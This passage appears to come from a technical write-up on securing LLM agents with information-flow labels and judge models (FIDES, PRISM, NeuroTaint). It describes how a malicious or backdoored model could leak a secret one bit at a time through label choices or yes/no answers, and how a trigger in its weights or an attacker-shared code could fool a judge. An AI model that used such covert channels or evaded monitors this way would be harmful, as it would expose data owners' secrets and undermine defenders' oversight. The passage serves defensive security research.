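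Even with the second run, the choice of label can leak a little information. A malicious model could make its first answer depend heavily on a secret document when one bit of the secret is 1 and ignore the document when the bit is 0. An outsider could then learn the bit from whether they receive an answer, because the system would keep the restrictive label and withhold the answer only when the bit is 1. With only two labels, the leak is at most one bit per question, but an outsider who can ask many questions could collect the whole secret.

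FIDES's variables also do not require trust in the weights, because the agent's model never receives the hidden contents. The yes-or-no answers are less safe, because a malicious separate model can use each answer to reveal one bit of a document or to push the agent towards a harmful action.

### Using a separate, trusted model

Using a separate, trusted model to decide which labels to drop prevents the suspect model from directly influencing the verdict, but it doesn't give the trusted model the information it needs. PRISM and NeuroTaint already use language models as judges, and these need not share weights with the model they are judging. A judge that reads the text may be unable to recognise a code shared only by the suspect model and an attacker. NeuroTaint's judge has to guess whether an agent would have acted differently without a document, and it is likely to guess wrong if the reason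 is a trigger stored only in the suspect's weights.

The cryptographic results rule out a general test that would certify a model as clean, so a defender's trust in the judge has to rest on knowing who trained it and how. Even a clean judge reads the untrusted text, and an instruction planted there may mislead it.

A trusted model would be more useful before the suspect model runs. It could read the question, pick the documents needed to answer it, and pass on only those. The software would then give the answer the combined labels of the documents the suspect model received. An unnecessary document could add an unnecessary label, and a missing document would make the answer worse, but neither mistake would make the answer's label too permissive for the documents used. The selection could still reveal something about the documents left out, but the suspect weights would have no control over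 which documents were selected.
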